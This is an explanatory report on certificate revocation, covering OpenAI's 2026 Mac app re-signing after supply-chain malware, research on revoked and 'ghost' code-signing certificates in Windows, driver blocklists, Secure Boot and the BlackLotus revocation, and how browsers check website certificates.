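In 2026, OpenAI had to replace the certificate it used to sign four Mac apps used by the public: ChatGPT Desktop, the programming tools Codex and Codex CLI, and the Atlas browser. The job that ran the poisoned Axios package on 31 March had access to that certificate. Because the apps shared it, OpenAI had to issue new versions of all four. OpenAI blamed a configuration error. The job automatically used whichever version of a tool carried a given label, and it could use new packages as soon as they were published.

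OpenAI could wait from 10 April until 8 May to revoke the certificate because new notarizations were blocked. It had also reviewed every past notarization under the certificate and found nothing unexpected, which was good evidence that no notarized fake was already circulating.

The main remaining danger was that someone would persuade users to click past the warning on a fake app. Revoking the certificate immediately would have reduced that danger, but it might also have stopped some people from using the app's built-in updater, the easiest way to update. The wait seems reasonable because OpenAI had found no sign of misuse. It would have been much harder to defend if fake apps had already been spreading.

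OpenAI's notice did not make clear whether macOS would block every launch of the old apps or only first-time launches. macOS did block at least some copies that people had been using for months. In *macos deleted my chatgpt Atlas*, a post on Apple's support forum, Matiello11 (2026) described opening Atlas on about 8 May and seeing a message that it was malware, after which macOS deleted it. By 12 May, users around the world were reporting similar warnings about ChatGPT, according to AppleInsider's *If your Mac is saying the ChatGPT app is malware*.

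heise online's *Alleged malware* reported that warnings about old copies of ChatGPT, Codex and Atlas sometimes appeared without users opening the apps, for instance just after a restart, and that macOS moved the apps to the Trash. The site's editors saw this happen with Atlas. Current versions continued to work.

OpenAI had said that old versions might not work, but it didn't warn in its notice that macOS would call them malware and throw them away. The certificate's revocation may not fully explain this. According to Apple's guidance on notarization, the "Malware Blocked" message appears when Apple has issued a revocation ticket for the app, when XProtect recognises it as malware, or both. Apple may therefore have revoked the old versions' notarization as well. AppleInsider attributed the warnings to XProtect.

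The message was also wrong about what was in the apps. OpenAI had found no unauthorised changes to its published software and was withdrawing old versions because someone might misuse the certificate. Yet Apple tells users that this message means malware and that they shouldn't try to bypass it. In *Apple trashed CODEX this morning*, a developer who found Codex in the Trash suspected a feud between Apple and OpenAI. An Apple engineer replied with a link to OpenAI's April notice.

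Reinstalling usually solved the problem, but not always right away. When Matiello11 downloaded Atlas again from OpenAI's website, macOS deleted the new installer too. The installer may still have carried the old certificate, or it may have been an old copy.

OpenAI had put update notices in its apps, but people who rarely opened the apps could easily have missed the deadline. Its announcements don't give the number of old copies that remained on 8 May, so nobody outside OpenAI and Apple can calculate what share the revocation stopped. But the reports show that it stopped some copies already in use, which would have kept running under the narrower reading of OpenAI's notice.

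### A second replacement five days later

On 13 May OpenAI announced that it would have to replace its certificates again. Malware from the attack on TanStack, another widely used programming library, had infected two OpenAI employees' computers. The malware gave the attackers access to some of the company's source code repositories, which held signing certificates for several of its products.

After the first incident, OpenAI had started introducing protections against newly released malicious packages, including a minimum package age. It acknowledged that the two computers hadn't yet received the settings that would have blocked the download. The certificate it had introduced in April would therefore last only about two months, and people who had just updated their Mac apps would have to update them again.

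OpenAI followed the same plan as before, with a block on new notarizations and 30 days, until 12 June, for Mac users to update. The new notice had the same ambiguity about launches as April's, even though macOS had been deleting installed copies since about 8 May. It isn't clear whether the June revocation also caused macOS to delete installed copies.

This time the attack also affected OpenAI's signing keys for Windows, iOS and Android, and the company was re-signing all its apps with new certificates. But it set a deadline only for Mac users, and told Windows and iOS users that they didn't need to do anything.

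## Revoking the certificates that sign Windows programs

Apple issues and revokes the certificates for Mac software itself, but on Windows, independent certificate authorities (CAs) mostly do this. A developer buys a code-signing certificate from a CA that Windows trusts, and only that CA can revoke it. Microsoft therefore usually has to rely on a CA to revoke a criminal's certificate.

Revocation also does less on Windows than on a Mac. Kim and colleagues observed in 2018 that Windows treats a program with a revoked certificate as if it were unsigned. It warns that the publisher is unknown, but the user can run the program anyway. Stricter rules apply only to drivers and boot programs.

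### Why a revocation has to last indefinitely

A website's certificate stops working when it expires, so a CA can then drop it from its revocation list. A signed Windows program's signature can remain valid after the certificate expires if it has a trusted timestamp. To get one, the publisher sends a hash to a timestamping authority, which adds the current time, signs the result with its own key and returns it for the publisher to store in the file.

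Malware authors can get timestamps too. Kotzias, Matic and colleagues, in *Certified PUP* (2015), sent seven timestamping authorities 22 signed files from a malware collection, some with expired or revoked certificates. All seven authorities timestamped 20 of the files, and the other two failed only because their signatures were in the wrong place. The service was free, so the authorities had little reason to pay for checks.

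The signature on timestamped malware never expires, so the CA has to keep publishing the revocation for as long as anyone might open the file. In 2018 Kim and colleagues found that CAs often failed to do this. Of the 145,582 certificates they collected, 788 contained no address for either a revocation list or an OCSP server, so Windows could not check whether they had been revoked. All 788 had expired and could not sign anything new, but any timestamped malware already signed with them would stay valid.

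Other certificates contained revocation list addresses that no longer worked. Thirteen lists were unavailable throughout the study, and one certificate reseller had let the domain for its list lapse, so anyone could buy it. Another 278 certificates appeared on lists and later disappeared from them. One CA explained that a flaw in its system had been removing expired certificates.

Windows uses soft-fail for revocation checks, so it accepts a program when it can't find out whether the certificate is still good. It also queried the certificate authority's OCSP server before checking the authority's revocation list. For 19 certificates, the list showed a revocation but the server still reported the certificate as valid, and Windows accepted malware signed with them.

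### Choosing the effective date

A CA also has to choose the effective revocation date, and timestamped programs signed before that date stay valid.

Suppose a CA issues a certificate to a software company on 1 January. The company signs version 1 of its program in February and version 2 in April. Meanwhile, a thief copies the key and signs malware on 10 March. The company discovers the theft in June and asks the CA to revoke the certificate. The CA's choice of date has these effects:

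| Effective date | Version 1 (February) | Malware (10 March) | Version 2 (April) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 January | Invalid | Invalid | Invalid |
| 10 March | Valid | Invalid | Invalid |
| 1 May | Valid | Valid | Valid |

Hard revocation sets the revocation date to the day the certificate was issued or earlier, and soft revocation sets a later date. A revocation date in May, for example, would block only what a thief signed from May onwards.

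In this example, 10 March is the best date for a soft revocation, although it still invalidates the company's version 2. But the CA can choose that date only if it knows when the thief first used the key. If someone later finds malware that the thief signed on 3 March, its signature will still be valid.

The Stuxnet worm was signed with a key stolen from Realtek, a Taiwanese chip company. According to Kim, Kwon and Dumitras, in *Certified Malware* (2017), the revocation of Realtek's certificate took effect from the date the attackers signed the worm, so it also invalidated the legitimate programs that Realtek had signed after that date.

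Kotzias and colleagues proposed hard revocation for certificates that a CA had issued directly to criminals. In those cases there are no honest programs to protect, and a criminal could sign and timestamp a large stock of malware before releasing any of it. Soft revocation would then leave the whole stock valid. In their collection, 911 timestamped files had revoked certificates, but 655 still passed because their timestamps were earlier than the revocation. The researchers also noted that a criminal could report their own key as stolen, hoping the CA would choose a soft revocation and leave the earlier malware valid.

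The industry's rules have since made backdating easier. The internet standard for revocation lists has a separate field for the date when a certificate became invalid, but software commonly ignores it and reads the revocation date. CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot CSC-12* (2021) therefore told CAs to put the date of invalidity in the revocation-date field, even if it was in the past. It also let them correct the date later, so a CA that finds older malware can move the date back. In 2023, the forum tightened its requirements for certificates that sign suspect code (Morton, *Code Signing Revocation Requirements Updated*, 2023).

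DigiCert, a large CA, used hard revocation in 2026 after attackers reached its internal support portal. The attackers found codes that let them collect certificates customers had ordered but not yet received, and they used some of these to sign malware. In a statement quoted in Hackread's *Hackers Trick DigiCert Into Issuing Certificates Used to Sign Malware*, DigiCert said it had revoked the certificates it identified within 24 hours of discovery and dated each revocation to the day the certificate was issued. Cybersecurity Help's *DigiCert breach leads to theft of code signing certs* put the total at 60 certificates, 27 of them directly linked to the attacker.

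Hard revocation was an easy choice for the stolen certificates because the customers had never been able to sign anything with them. The 24 hours are counted from DigiCert's discovery, so they exclude the time the malware had already been circulating.

### What researchers found in 2018

Kim and colleagues combined seven datasets in 2018 to follow revocation from the discovery of abuse to the user's computer. The revocation delay averaged 171.4 days across 254 certificates and ranged from one day to 1,553 days. This average excludes certificates that CAs never revoked. In their 2017 study, they had estimated that about 80% of abused certificates were still unrevoked 5.6 years after they first signed malware.

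The 2018 study also estimated how many abused certificates security companies had missed. It used mark-recapture, a method developed for counting wild animals. Suppose one source knows of n₁ abused certificates, another knows of n₂, and p of them appear in both. If the two sources found their certificates independently, the total number is about

n₁n₂ / p.

If one source listed 60 certificates, the other listed 50, and 10 appeared in both, the estimated total would be 300, although the two sources together list only 100. Kim and colleagues applied the method to data from Symantec, a large antivirus company, and VirusTotal. They estimated that between 1,004 and 1,786 unrevoked certificates had been used to sign malware, depending on the week. This was 2.74 times the number in the data, so Symantec and VirusTotal together had recorded about 36.5% of the estimated total. The paper's summary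 instead presents this figure as the share that a large antivirus vendor can see.

The estimate is rough. Security companies share malware samples, which makes p larger and the estimated total too small, so the true share could be lower than 36.5%. On the other hand, the Symantec data included only certificates that CAs had revoked by the end of the study, and Symantec may have known of others.

CAs had chosen soft revocation in 4,481 of 5,410 cases. In 132 of these soft revocations, the effective date was later than the certificate's expiry, so the revocation had no effect on any properly timestamped program. According to the paper's summary, wrong dates on 62 certificates left 402 malware files valid, but the figures in its detailed results are 45 certificates and 250 files. In the worst case, the CA's date was 1,019 days too late.

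### Three million signed files

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues published a much larger study, *Understanding the Status and Strategies of the Code Signing Abuse Ecosystem*, in 2026. They started with nearly 7 million files that VirusShare, a public malware collection, had released between October 2020 and October 2024. About 177,000 of these were signed Windows programs. The researchers added 3.8 million signed programs that a security company had collected since 2006 and flagged as malicious. They then removed duplicates and kept only files that at least three antivirus engines on VirusTotal had flagged, which left 3,216,113.

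Of these files, about 1.9 million were unwanted programs such as adware. Most of the remaining 1.3 million were malware with an invalid signature, often one copied from another program. Only 228,206 malware files were signed with certificates from trusted CAs. The study's main findings on revocation concern these files and their 11,797 certificates.

CAs had revoked 2,072 of those certificates, or 17.56%. One unrevoked certificate, dating from 2013, had been used to sign 2,089 malware files. Microsoft's verification tool, which checks for revocation, still accepted 91,346 of the 228,206 files, or 40%.

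Expired certificates seem to explain more of the other 137,000 failures than revocation does. The certificates for 178,376 files had not been revoked, so at least 87,000 of those files must have failed for another reason. Most of the 87,000 probably had an expired certificate and no timestamp, since expiry is the only other error that the researchers list for files of this kind. Expiry required no action from anyone, but it invalidated these signatures only because the attackers had not timestamped their malware.

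The researchers also checked the effective dates of 1,354 revoked certificates that had signed timestamped malware. In 322 cases (23.78%), the date was later than the first known malware, which left 2,792 malicious files validly signed. The CAs had used hard revocation for 941 of the certificates. Hard revocation can't miss any malicious files, so all 322 errors must have been among the 413 soft revocations. About 78% of the soft revocations therefore missed at least one known malicious file.

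This is strong evidence against soft revocation as a way to stop malware, but hard revocation would often harm innocent companies and their customers. Zhao and colleagues found that 78% of stolen certificates were still used to sign legitimate software after the theft. In Kim and colleagues' 2017 sample, CAs had revoked only 15% of the certificates stolen from real publishers, compared with 41% of those issued to impostors. Concern for the publishers' customers may explain part of the difference.

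### Has revocation become rarer?

Zhao and colleagues note that the revocation rate was lower than in the 2017 study, in which CAs had revoked 27 of 111 certificates, but the two studies used different kinds of samples. For the 2017 study, Kim and colleagues started from antivirus reports on Symantec customers' computers, excluded publishers of unwanted programs, and counted a file as malware only if at least 20 antivirus engines flagged it. This left 189 properly signed files. CAs may be more likely to hear about malware that so many products recognise. All 111 certificates had expired, whereas the newer sample includes recent ones that CAs may yet revoke.

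The 2017 sample is also small. Even if the 111 certificates had been chosen at random, the 95% confidence interval for the revocation rate would run from about 16% to 32%, which includes the 2026 figure. The comparison of wrong dates has the same problem, because the 2017 rate of 26% comes from only seven of 27 certificates.

Kotzias and colleagues' 2015 study is a better comparison because it also used files from VirusShare, set a low threshold for calling a file malicious, and separated malware from unwanted programs in a similar way.

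| Year of study | Certificates used for malware | Share revoked | Engines needed to count a file |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 2015 | about 630 | 16.7% | more than 3 |
| 2017 | 111 | 24.3% | at least 20 |
| 2026 | 11,797 | 17.6% | at least 3 |

The revocation rates for 2015 and 2026 are almost the same, so revocation has probably changed little overall. But Zhao and colleagues found that revocations were concentrated among certificates issued in recent years, especially after 2019, which suggests that CAs are paying more attention to new cases and leaving old ones alone.

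The 2026 rate may be somewhat too low, because the researchers took their count from revocation lists. In 2015 Kotzias and colleagues found almost all revocations through OCSP and only a handful on the lists, and suggested that CAs were removing expired certificates from the lists. If some CAs still do this, the new study will have missed some revocations. That wouldn't change the count of 91,346 files that Microsoft's tool accepted.

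### Ghost certificates

Some certificates can no longer be revoked, even if the CA wants to. Zhao and colleagues call these "ghost certificates". The problem comes from the way CAs sign their revocation lists.

A CA usually issues developers' certificates from an intermediate certificate, which has its own key and expiry date. By default, Windows expects the CA to sign revocation lists and OCSP answers with that same intermediate certificate. Some CAs follow a European standard that requires them to destroy an intermediate's key when the certificate expires. This prevents anyone from stealing the key, but it also prevents the CA from signing a new list. If someone then reports a developer's certificate for signing malware, the CA can't issue a revocation that Windows would accept by default. The signature on timestamped malware stays valid, because all the certificates involved were valid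 when the attacker signed it.

Of the 9,725 unrevoked certificates in the study that had signed malware, 3,789 (39%) met the conditions for a ghost certificate. The issuing certificate had expired for 3,545 of these, and the CA had revoked it for 35. CAs that had shut down, such as StartCom, had issued 411. These categories overlap. The researchers identified ghost certificates from data about the revocation lists and did not ask a CA to try revoking each one. But a major CA confirmed that it could not revoke some of the certificates they had reported, because the intermediate certificate had expired.

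The number of ghost certificates will keep growing under the current rules. Every intermediate certificate eventually expires, and any abused certificate that the CA hasn't revoked by then permanently becomes a ghost. Discovering abuse late is therefore worse for a signed program than for a website, because the CA can't correct its mistake after the intermediate certificate expires.

One ghost certificate dates from 2016. It signed more than 60 harmless programs before it began signing malware, including a file linked to the hacking group APT27. Windows now blocks that file but still accepts the certificate's signatures on other malware.

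Zhao and colleagues recommend that Windows accept revocation data signed with a separate key, which a CA could replace when it expired. Until Windows does, people can block a ghost certificate on their own computers by adding it to the Windows store of untrusted certificates. Kotzias and colleagues published a blacklist that users could add to this store, but blocking a certificate this way protects only the computers whose owners add it.

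### Attackers who get another certificate

Even a prompt hard revocation does little if the attacker has another certificate ready. In Zhao and colleagues' wider sample, which included unwanted programs, 59% of abused certificates belonged to groups that seemed to share an owner. The researchers grouped certificates with the same public key or very similar company names. Some applicants had replaced a capital I in a company's name with a lowercase L, or an ordinary space with a special character that looks the same.

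In 315 of these groups, CAs had revoked some of the certificates used for malware but not others. One attacker's malware was detected in June 2021, and the CA Sectigo hard-revoked the attacker's two earliest certificates. The attacker then used fake identities to obtain 16 more from Sectigo, which eventually revoked only seven of them. Industry rules forbid CAs from issuing certificates to anyone they know has deliberately signed malicious code, but a CA can apply this rule only if it recognises the applicant.

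Criminals can also pay someone else to obtain the certificates. Microsoft's *Exposing Fox Tempest* (2026) describes a group that signed malware, including ransomware, for other criminals. The group set up hundreds of accounts on Microsoft's cloud to get fraudulent certificates from Artifact Signing, Microsoft's own signing service. Microsoft, as the issuer, revoked more than 1,000 certificates. Zhao and colleagues had found unusually little abuse of Microsoft's certificates in data up to 2024. They suggested that the company was very good at preventing abuse, but the Fox Tempest case makes that explanation less plausible.

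The Fox Tempest certificates were valid for only 72 hours, according to Malwarebytes' *Fake malware-signing service Fox Tempest dismantled by Microsoft* (2026). That was still long enough to sign a customer's file. The rest of the industry is also moving towards shorter lifetimes, and Encryption Consulting reports that a new limit on how long code-signing certificates can be valid took effect on 1 March 2026. A short lifetime gives a thief less time to sign new malware with a stolen key, but it does nothing about malware that already has a timestamp.

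### What a valid signature does for malware

Antivirus software can still catch malware that has a valid signature. The study included only files that three or more antivirus engines had flagged, and 91,346 of these passed Microsoft's check. For malware whose type of certificate abuse Zhao and colleagues could identify, the average was between 34 and 41 engines. An up-to-date antivirus program would probably stop most of these files, whatever their signatures.

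Windows also has SmartScreen, which judges downloaded programs partly by the publisher's reputation. Malware signed with a new certificate in an unknown company's name may therefore still trigger a warning. In 2017, however, Kim and colleagues noted that publishers with an Extended Validation certificate, which requires stricter identity checks, received a good reputation immediately. The certificates stolen through DigiCert's support portal were Extended Validation certificates.

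These defences take time to catch up with new malware. In Zhao and colleagues' data, an average of 51 days passed between the signing of a malware file and its first detection on VirusTotal, rising to 66 days for malware signed with stolen keys.

A signature can also make antivirus software less likely to flag a file. For the 2017 study, Kim and colleagues took five ransomware files that nearly all the engines on VirusTotal recognised and copied signatures from other programs onto them. The signatures were invalid because they didn't match the files. Even so, 34 antivirus products that had detected the original ransomware missed at least one of the altered versions, and the detection rate fell by 20.7% on average. The researchers thought the products used signatures to decide which files to scan first, without checking them properly. One company said it would fix the problem.

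A valid signature presumably helps malware at least as much. Microsoft's *Disrupting Fox Tempest* (2026) reported that people were more likely to open the signed malware and that security software was more likely to let it through. Revocation removes this advantage, but it doesn't delete the file or stop it from running. In the 2017 tests, Windows didn't warn about a program with an invalid signature if it came from a USB drive and didn't ask for administrator rights.

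## Blocking signed drivers and boot programs in Windows

A driver is a program that lets the operating system control a piece of hardware. It runs in the kernel, the core of Windows, where it can read or change almost anything on the machine. Boot programs run earlier and start Windows. Both are harder to recall than ordinary apps because many of them load before the PC has a network connection. The PC can't check online whether their certificates are still valid, so any instruction to block them must already be on the machine.

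Blocking a driver or boot program can also do more damage than blocking an app. When macOS deleted old copies of ChatGPT in May 2026, users could download new ones, but someone whose PC won't start can't use it to download a fix. On 2 December 2026 Microsoft confirmed that some Windows 11 PCs were restarting repeatedly or hanging at the Windows logo because Windows could not load an old driver installed by disc-burning software. According to KBY Technologies' *PxHlpa64.sys Windows 11 Boot Loop*, owners had to open a recovery screen and type a command to rename the driver. Microsoft had not said which change in its recent updates caused the failure, so it may not have been a deliberate block, though a deliberate one could have the same effect.

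### Drivers with revoked certificates

Since Windows Vista, 64-bit versions of Windows have refused to load unsigned drivers. But Windows has still loaded some drivers after a CA revoked their certificates. *DirtyMoe*, a 2021 study by Gen Digital, the company behind Avast antivirus, tested this with malware whose driver had a revoked certificate. Windows still loaded the driver after the researchers saved the CA's revocation list on the test PC and restarted it.

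The PC already had the list, so the lack of a network connection can't be the whole explanation. The researchers also pointed to the need to start up quickly and stay compatible with old drivers.

Even prompt revocation can achieve little. The CA revoked one certificate in the study in April 2011, 26 days after it became valid, yet Avast recorded about 10,500 cases of files signed with it over the eight years to 2021, and the numbers were rising again. Three-quarters of the cases involved drivers. In February 2026, Help Net Security's *Why a decade-old EnCase driver still works as an EDR killer* reported that attackers had used a legitimate driver whose certificate a CA had revoked more than ten years earlier.

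Microsoft relies instead on lists that it supplies with Windows. One is a revocation list called Driver.STL, to which Microsoft has added malicious drivers that had passed its own certification. Another, the vulnerable driver blocklist, also covers drivers from honest companies if they contain flaws that attackers could use to take control of Windows. Microsoft is cautious about blocking these drivers because people may depend on them every day.

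### A blocklist that stopped updating

Microsoft introduced the blocklist in 2018 as an optional feature of Windows 10 and turned it on by default in the 2022 update to Windows 11. In 2020 Microsoft wrote that it sent the list to devices through Windows Update. But The Stack's *Windows fails to update vulnerable driver blocklist for THREE YEARS* reports that in 2022 the security researcher Will Dormann found a list dated 12 December 2019 on a fully patched Windows 10 PC. PCs were using the list that came with their version of Windows and never downloading a newer one.

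Microsoft fixed this in an October 2022 update. For almost three years, PCs like the one Dormann examined had received none of the additions to the list, even though Windows Update treated them as up to date.

Even when the updates work, they are slow. Microsoft updates the list with each major release of Windows, typically once or twice a year, and occasionally in between. Its release notes, reproduced by Devicebase (2025), record additions in January and April 2025. If updates came exactly six months apart, a newly discovered driver would go unblocked for three months on average. If the driver is already running when the new list arrives, Windows doesn't stop it until the PC restarts.

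The list on PCs is also deliberately incomplete. Microsoft publishes a fuller version online, but often holds back some blocks from ordinary PCs while manufacturers move their customers to repaired drivers. In September 2025 the US cybersecurity agency CISA warned in *Microsoft Windows inconsistent driver blocking* (2025) that Windows did not adequately block drivers with known flaws. Some entries had stayed off PCs for longer than the monthly update cycle would explain. Microsoft replied that most users get a smaller list to avoid compatibility problems, according to *CVE-2022-50238* (2025), an entry from Spain's cybersecurity institute, INCIBE. Organisations can install the full list if they accept the risk that something will stop working.

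In 2026 Microsoft went further and stopped trusting a class of old drivers by default. Under a programme that began in the early 2000s, CAs had issued certificates to driver makers, who kept their own signing keys, and some of the keys were stolen. Microsoft ended the programme in 2021 and all the certificates have since expired, but Windows still trusted many of the drivers. Waxman (2026) announced in *Advancing Windows driver security* that from April Windows would accept only drivers that Microsoft had certified and those on an allow list of reputable older drivers. Microsoft based the policy on two years of data about which drivers PCs load.

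Even this change doesn't apply to every PC at once. Microsoft's *The Windows Driver Policy* explains that Windows records violations but doesn't block them until the PC has completed 100 hours of use and three restarts without loading a forbidden driver. If it loads one, both counts go back to zero. A PC used eight hours a day would need 13 days to reach 100 hours. If its owner used an old scanner with a forbidden driver every ten days, Windows would never start blocking. The policy therefore blocks old drivers only on PCs that don't need them.

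### Secure Boot's allowed and forbidden lists

Boot programs run before Windows can enforce its own policies, so the PC's firmware, the software built into its main circuit board, checks them using a feature called Secure Boot. The firmware stores an allowed list (DB) and a forbidden list (DBX), whose entries can be certificates or hashes of individual programs. It runs a boot program only if the program matches an entry on the allowed list and none on the forbidden list.

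Microsoft distributes updates to the forbidden list, and the firmware accepts them if they are signed with a key trusted for that purpose. The list is stored in the firmware, so erasing the disk does not remove it.

Firmware typically has about 32 kilobytes for the revocation list, enough for fewer than 700 hashes at 48 bytes each. In 2020 researchers disclosed BootHole, a flaw in GRUB, the program that starts most Linux systems. Every Linux distributor builds its own versions of GRUB, each with a different hash. Blocking the affected programs took three certificates and 150 hashes, which used about 10 kilobytes, almost a third of the space, so a few more flaws like BootHole would have filled the list.

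Blocking by minimum version number takes much less space than listing each blocked version. Linux developers and Microsoft developed a scheme called SBAT, in which each boot program carries a security generation number and the PC stores the lowest number it will accept. Raising that minimum by one blocks every earlier generation, however many versions there are.

Microsoft later added a similar check to the Windows boot manager, the program that starts Windows. The boot manager compares its own number with one stored in the firmware and won't run if its own is lower. Because the boot manager checks itself, this method can't stop versions that Microsoft released before adding the check, which were the ones BlackLotus used.

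### The BlackLotus revocation

BlackLotus is a bootkit, malware that loads early in the startup process to control the operating system. In March 2023, researchers at the security company ESET confirmed that it could get past Secure Boot on fully updated Windows 11 PCs. It exploited a known flaw in old boot managers. Microsoft had already fixed the flaw in newer versions, but the old ones still had valid signatures and were not on the forbidden list, so Microsoft had to recall its own software to protect PCs.

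Microsoft's *How to manage the Windows Boot Manager revocations for Secure Boot changes* (2023, revised many times since) describes the stages of revocation.

| Date | Stage |
|---|---|
| 9 May 2023 | Microsoft releases protections that administrators have to turn on manually. |
| 11 July 2023 | Microsoft simplifies the steps for turning them on. |
| 9 April 2024 | Microsoft replaces them with an optional revocation of the 2011 certificate behind its existing boot managers, and asks customers to test it. |
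| 9 July 2024 | Microsoft encourages customers to start applying the revocation and adds the minimum version number. |
| Late August 2026 | The revocation is still optional, and Microsoft has announced no date for making it compulsory. |

The 2023 protections blocked some boot managers by version number and others individually. Ogbuanya (2024), in *Revoking vulnerable Windows boot managers*, explained that Microsoft had since found several ways around these protections. Blocking the 2011 certificate is more reliable because Microsoft doesn't have to find and list every vulnerable version. But it also blocks every harmless boot manager signed with that certificate, so a PC needs a new certificate and boot manager first. Microsoft's update tool enforces that order.

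Microsoft made the protections optional because owners had to prepare for them. Its 2023 notice, *Additional guidance for devices using Secure Boot to address CVE-2023-24932*, warned that applying the revocations without preparation could cause problems on a device. Once a PC blocks the 2011 certificate, it can no longer start from an older recovery drive or Windows installer. Companies that start PCs over a network can't update the boot files on the server until every PC that uses it trusts the new certificate.

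Some firmware also fails to handle the change. Certain VMware virtual machines would not start after the update, and Microsoft withheld it from some HP computers and from devices with Qualcomm chips. Microsoft says it can't test every combination of hardware and firmware, so organisations should try the change on at least one device of each type they use. Owners can't undo the revocation while they keep using Secure Boot, even by reformatting the disk.

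The case for waiting is stronger because an attacker needs administrator rights or physical access to a PC before using BlackLotus on it, and because the revocation doesn't clean a PC that is already infected. But a long optional phase leaves many PCs exposed, since applying the revocation involves typing commands as an administrator, which few home users are likely to do. Microsoft has promised at least six months' notice before it makes the revocation compulsory. If it keeps that promise, enforcement can't begin before late February 2027, almost four years after the first protections.

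The deeper software sits in a machine, the longer its maker tends to delay enforcement. Apple can block an app within minutes, while Microsoft's additions to its driver blocklist can take months to reach PCs. Microsoft has also left the boot manager revocation optional for more than three years. The comparison is rough, because the threats differ and most of the evidence comes from one company. Still, Microsoft explains its caution about drivers and boot programs in much the same way, saying it doesn't want to disable working machines.

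### The Linux failures of August 2024

On 13 August 2024, a month after it began encouraging customers to apply the BlackLotus revocation, Microsoft released a Windows update that stopped Linux from starting on some PCs. The update raised the minimum SBAT version to block old copies of GRUB with a flaw disclosed in 2022. Microsoft intended to skip PCs that had both Windows and Linux installed, but its detection method missed some. Those PCs displayed the message "Something has gone seriously wrong" when users tried to start Linux.

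A Windows update could stop Linux from starting because both systems depend on the same firmware settings. The usual workaround was to turn off Secure Boot, the protection the update was meant to strengthen, then start Linux and delete the new setting. Microsoft left the setting out of its September updates and released a full fix in May 2025, nine months after the original update.

### What the 2026 certificate expiry stops

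The Secure Boot certificates that Microsoft issued in 2011 expired in 2026. The certificate for the key that authorises changes to the allowed and forbidden lists expired on 24 June, according to Space Daily's *In 2011, Microsoft signed the Secure Boot certificates that still sit inside* (2026). The certificate used to sign Windows boot managers expired last, on 19 October, according to Pixel Magazine's *Certificados do Secure Boot expiram hoje, vê já o teu Windows* (2026).

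PCs that haven't received the replacement certificates, issued in 2023, still start normally and install ordinary Windows updates. Microsoft's *Windows Secure Boot certificate expiration and CA updates* explains that these PCs no longer get new protection for the startup process. They can't receive new boot managers, additions to the forbidden list or fixes for newly discovered startup flaws.

Certificate expiry makes later revocations harder in Windows, though it can replace revocation on devices that refuse anything out of date. Old boot managers, including those that BlackLotus can use, keep working after their certificate expires unless the PC's forbidden list blocks them. A PC without the new certificates can't receive future additions to that list. In the formula for residual copies, each such PC lowers r, the share of copies that an order can reach. Its owner may not notice, because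 the PC seems to work as before.

Microsoft has been installing the new certificates automatically on PCs it is confident can accept them, but removing the old one remains optional. Blocking a certificate can stop a PC from starting, which adding one rarely does. Some PCs need a firmware update from their manufacturer before they can accept the changes. If the manufacturer no longer supports the model, Microsoft recommends upgrading the device.

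## How web browsers check for revoked certificates, and the move to short lifetimes

A website proves its identity with a certificate each time a browser opens an encrypted connection to it. Someone who steals the site's private key can impersonate the site until browsers stop accepting that certificate. The site's owner can ask the certificate authority (CA) to revoke it, but the revocation then has to reach billions of browsers that neither the owner nor the CA controls.

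A browser can easily refuse to open a site once it has the information that the site's certificate was revoked. Getting that information to the browser is harder, and browser makers and certificate authorities (CAs) have struggled with it for more than 25 years. They have tried several methods, turning to each new one because of faults in the last.

### Lists that grew too large

Under the original design, a browser checked a certificate by downloading the CA's whole list of revoked certificates, the CRL. In April 2026, one CRL from Let's Encrypt, a non-profit CA that issues more certificates than any other, had 1,562 entries, according to *Revocation of X.509 certificates* (2026), an article from APNIC, the Asia-Pacific internet address registry. The list was valid for nine days, so a browser using a saved copy could miss a new revocation for that long.

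Checking every site a person visits would require many such lists. CAs publish about 3,000 of them, totaling 300 megabytes (MB), according to *CRLite*, an August 2025 article by Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser. Each day, CAs add tens of thousands of newly revoked certificates to the lists and remove a similar number that have expired.

Sending out the lists is expensive for CAs too. In 2014 researchers disclosed Heartbleed, a flaw in a widely used encryption library that could leak websites' private keys, and many sites had their certificates revoked as a precaution. *Clubcards for the WebPKI* (Schanck, 2025) cites an estimate by the network company Cloudflare that these revocations added $400,000 to one CA's monthly bandwidth bill.

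### Asking about one certificate at a time

OCSP, standardised in 1999, let a browser check the status of a single certificate instead. Ristić (2025), in *The Slow Death of OCSP*, recounts that Internet Explorer turned it on by default only in 2006 and Firefox in 2008. CAs had received little OCSP traffic until then and had invested little in their servers, which were often slow or unavailable once browsers began to use them.

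The queries delayed web pages. In 2012 a successful check typically took about 300 milliseconds, and the average was nearly a second, according to ImperialViolet's *Revocation checking and Chrome's CRL* (2012). A page that loads material from dozens of sites may need dozens of checks.

Like Apple's checks on Mac apps, the queries also revealed what people were doing. The CA and anyone watching the network could learn which site someone at a particular internet address was about to visit.

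The answers to these online checks could also be days old, because CAs prepared them in advance and let browsers and delivery networks save them. Ristić surveyed several popular CAs in 2025 and found that their answers were valid for about seven days, within an industry limit of ten.

### Why soft-fail does not stop an attacker

Revocation checks caused delay and loss of privacy, and Chrome developer Adam Langley argued that they also failed to catch stolen certificates. For *Revocation doesn't work* (2011), published on his blog ImperialViolet, he set up a program between a browser and the internet that answered every revocation check with an error. Internet Explorer 8 and Safari opened secure sites normally. Firefox only removed the special marking it gave to sites that had passed stricter identity checks. Chrome on Windows displayed a small warning that Langley expected many people to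 ignore.

Browsers behaved this way because they used soft-fail. Langley, who argued against it most fully in 2014, pointed out that a stolen key is useful only to someone who can intercept traffic between the victim and the real site. Most attackers who can do that are close to the victim, such as someone running a fake Wi-Fi network, an employee of an internet provider, or a government that controls a country's cables. Such an attacker handles all the victim's traffic and can also block the OCSP query, so the browser gets no answer and accepts the revoked certificate.

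Some attackers can redirect traffic meant for the website but can't touch the victim's other connections, for instance because they have tampered with the site's entry in the internet's address system. The victim's revocation query then gets through. In 2011 Langley accepted that revocation would work in this case, but by 2014 he had changed his mind for two reasons, which he explains on ImperialViolet. First, the attacker can save an OCSP answer from before the revocation and send it with the certificate, and site owners usually notice and correct a hijacking before that answer expires. Second, the attacker can get a new certificate. CAs confirm that an applicant controls a site by sending an email or looking for a special page on it, and someone who has hijacked the site can pass either test. If the owner has that certificate revoked, the attacker can go to another CA.

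Langley's conclusion that online checks were useless because they didn't stop attacks is slightly too strong. An old OCSP response stays valid for about a week, while certificates at the time lasted for years, so a check would have limited an attacker who had a stolen key but couldn't obtain a new certificate. But that case is narrow, and the checks would have slowed pages and reduced privacy for everyone.

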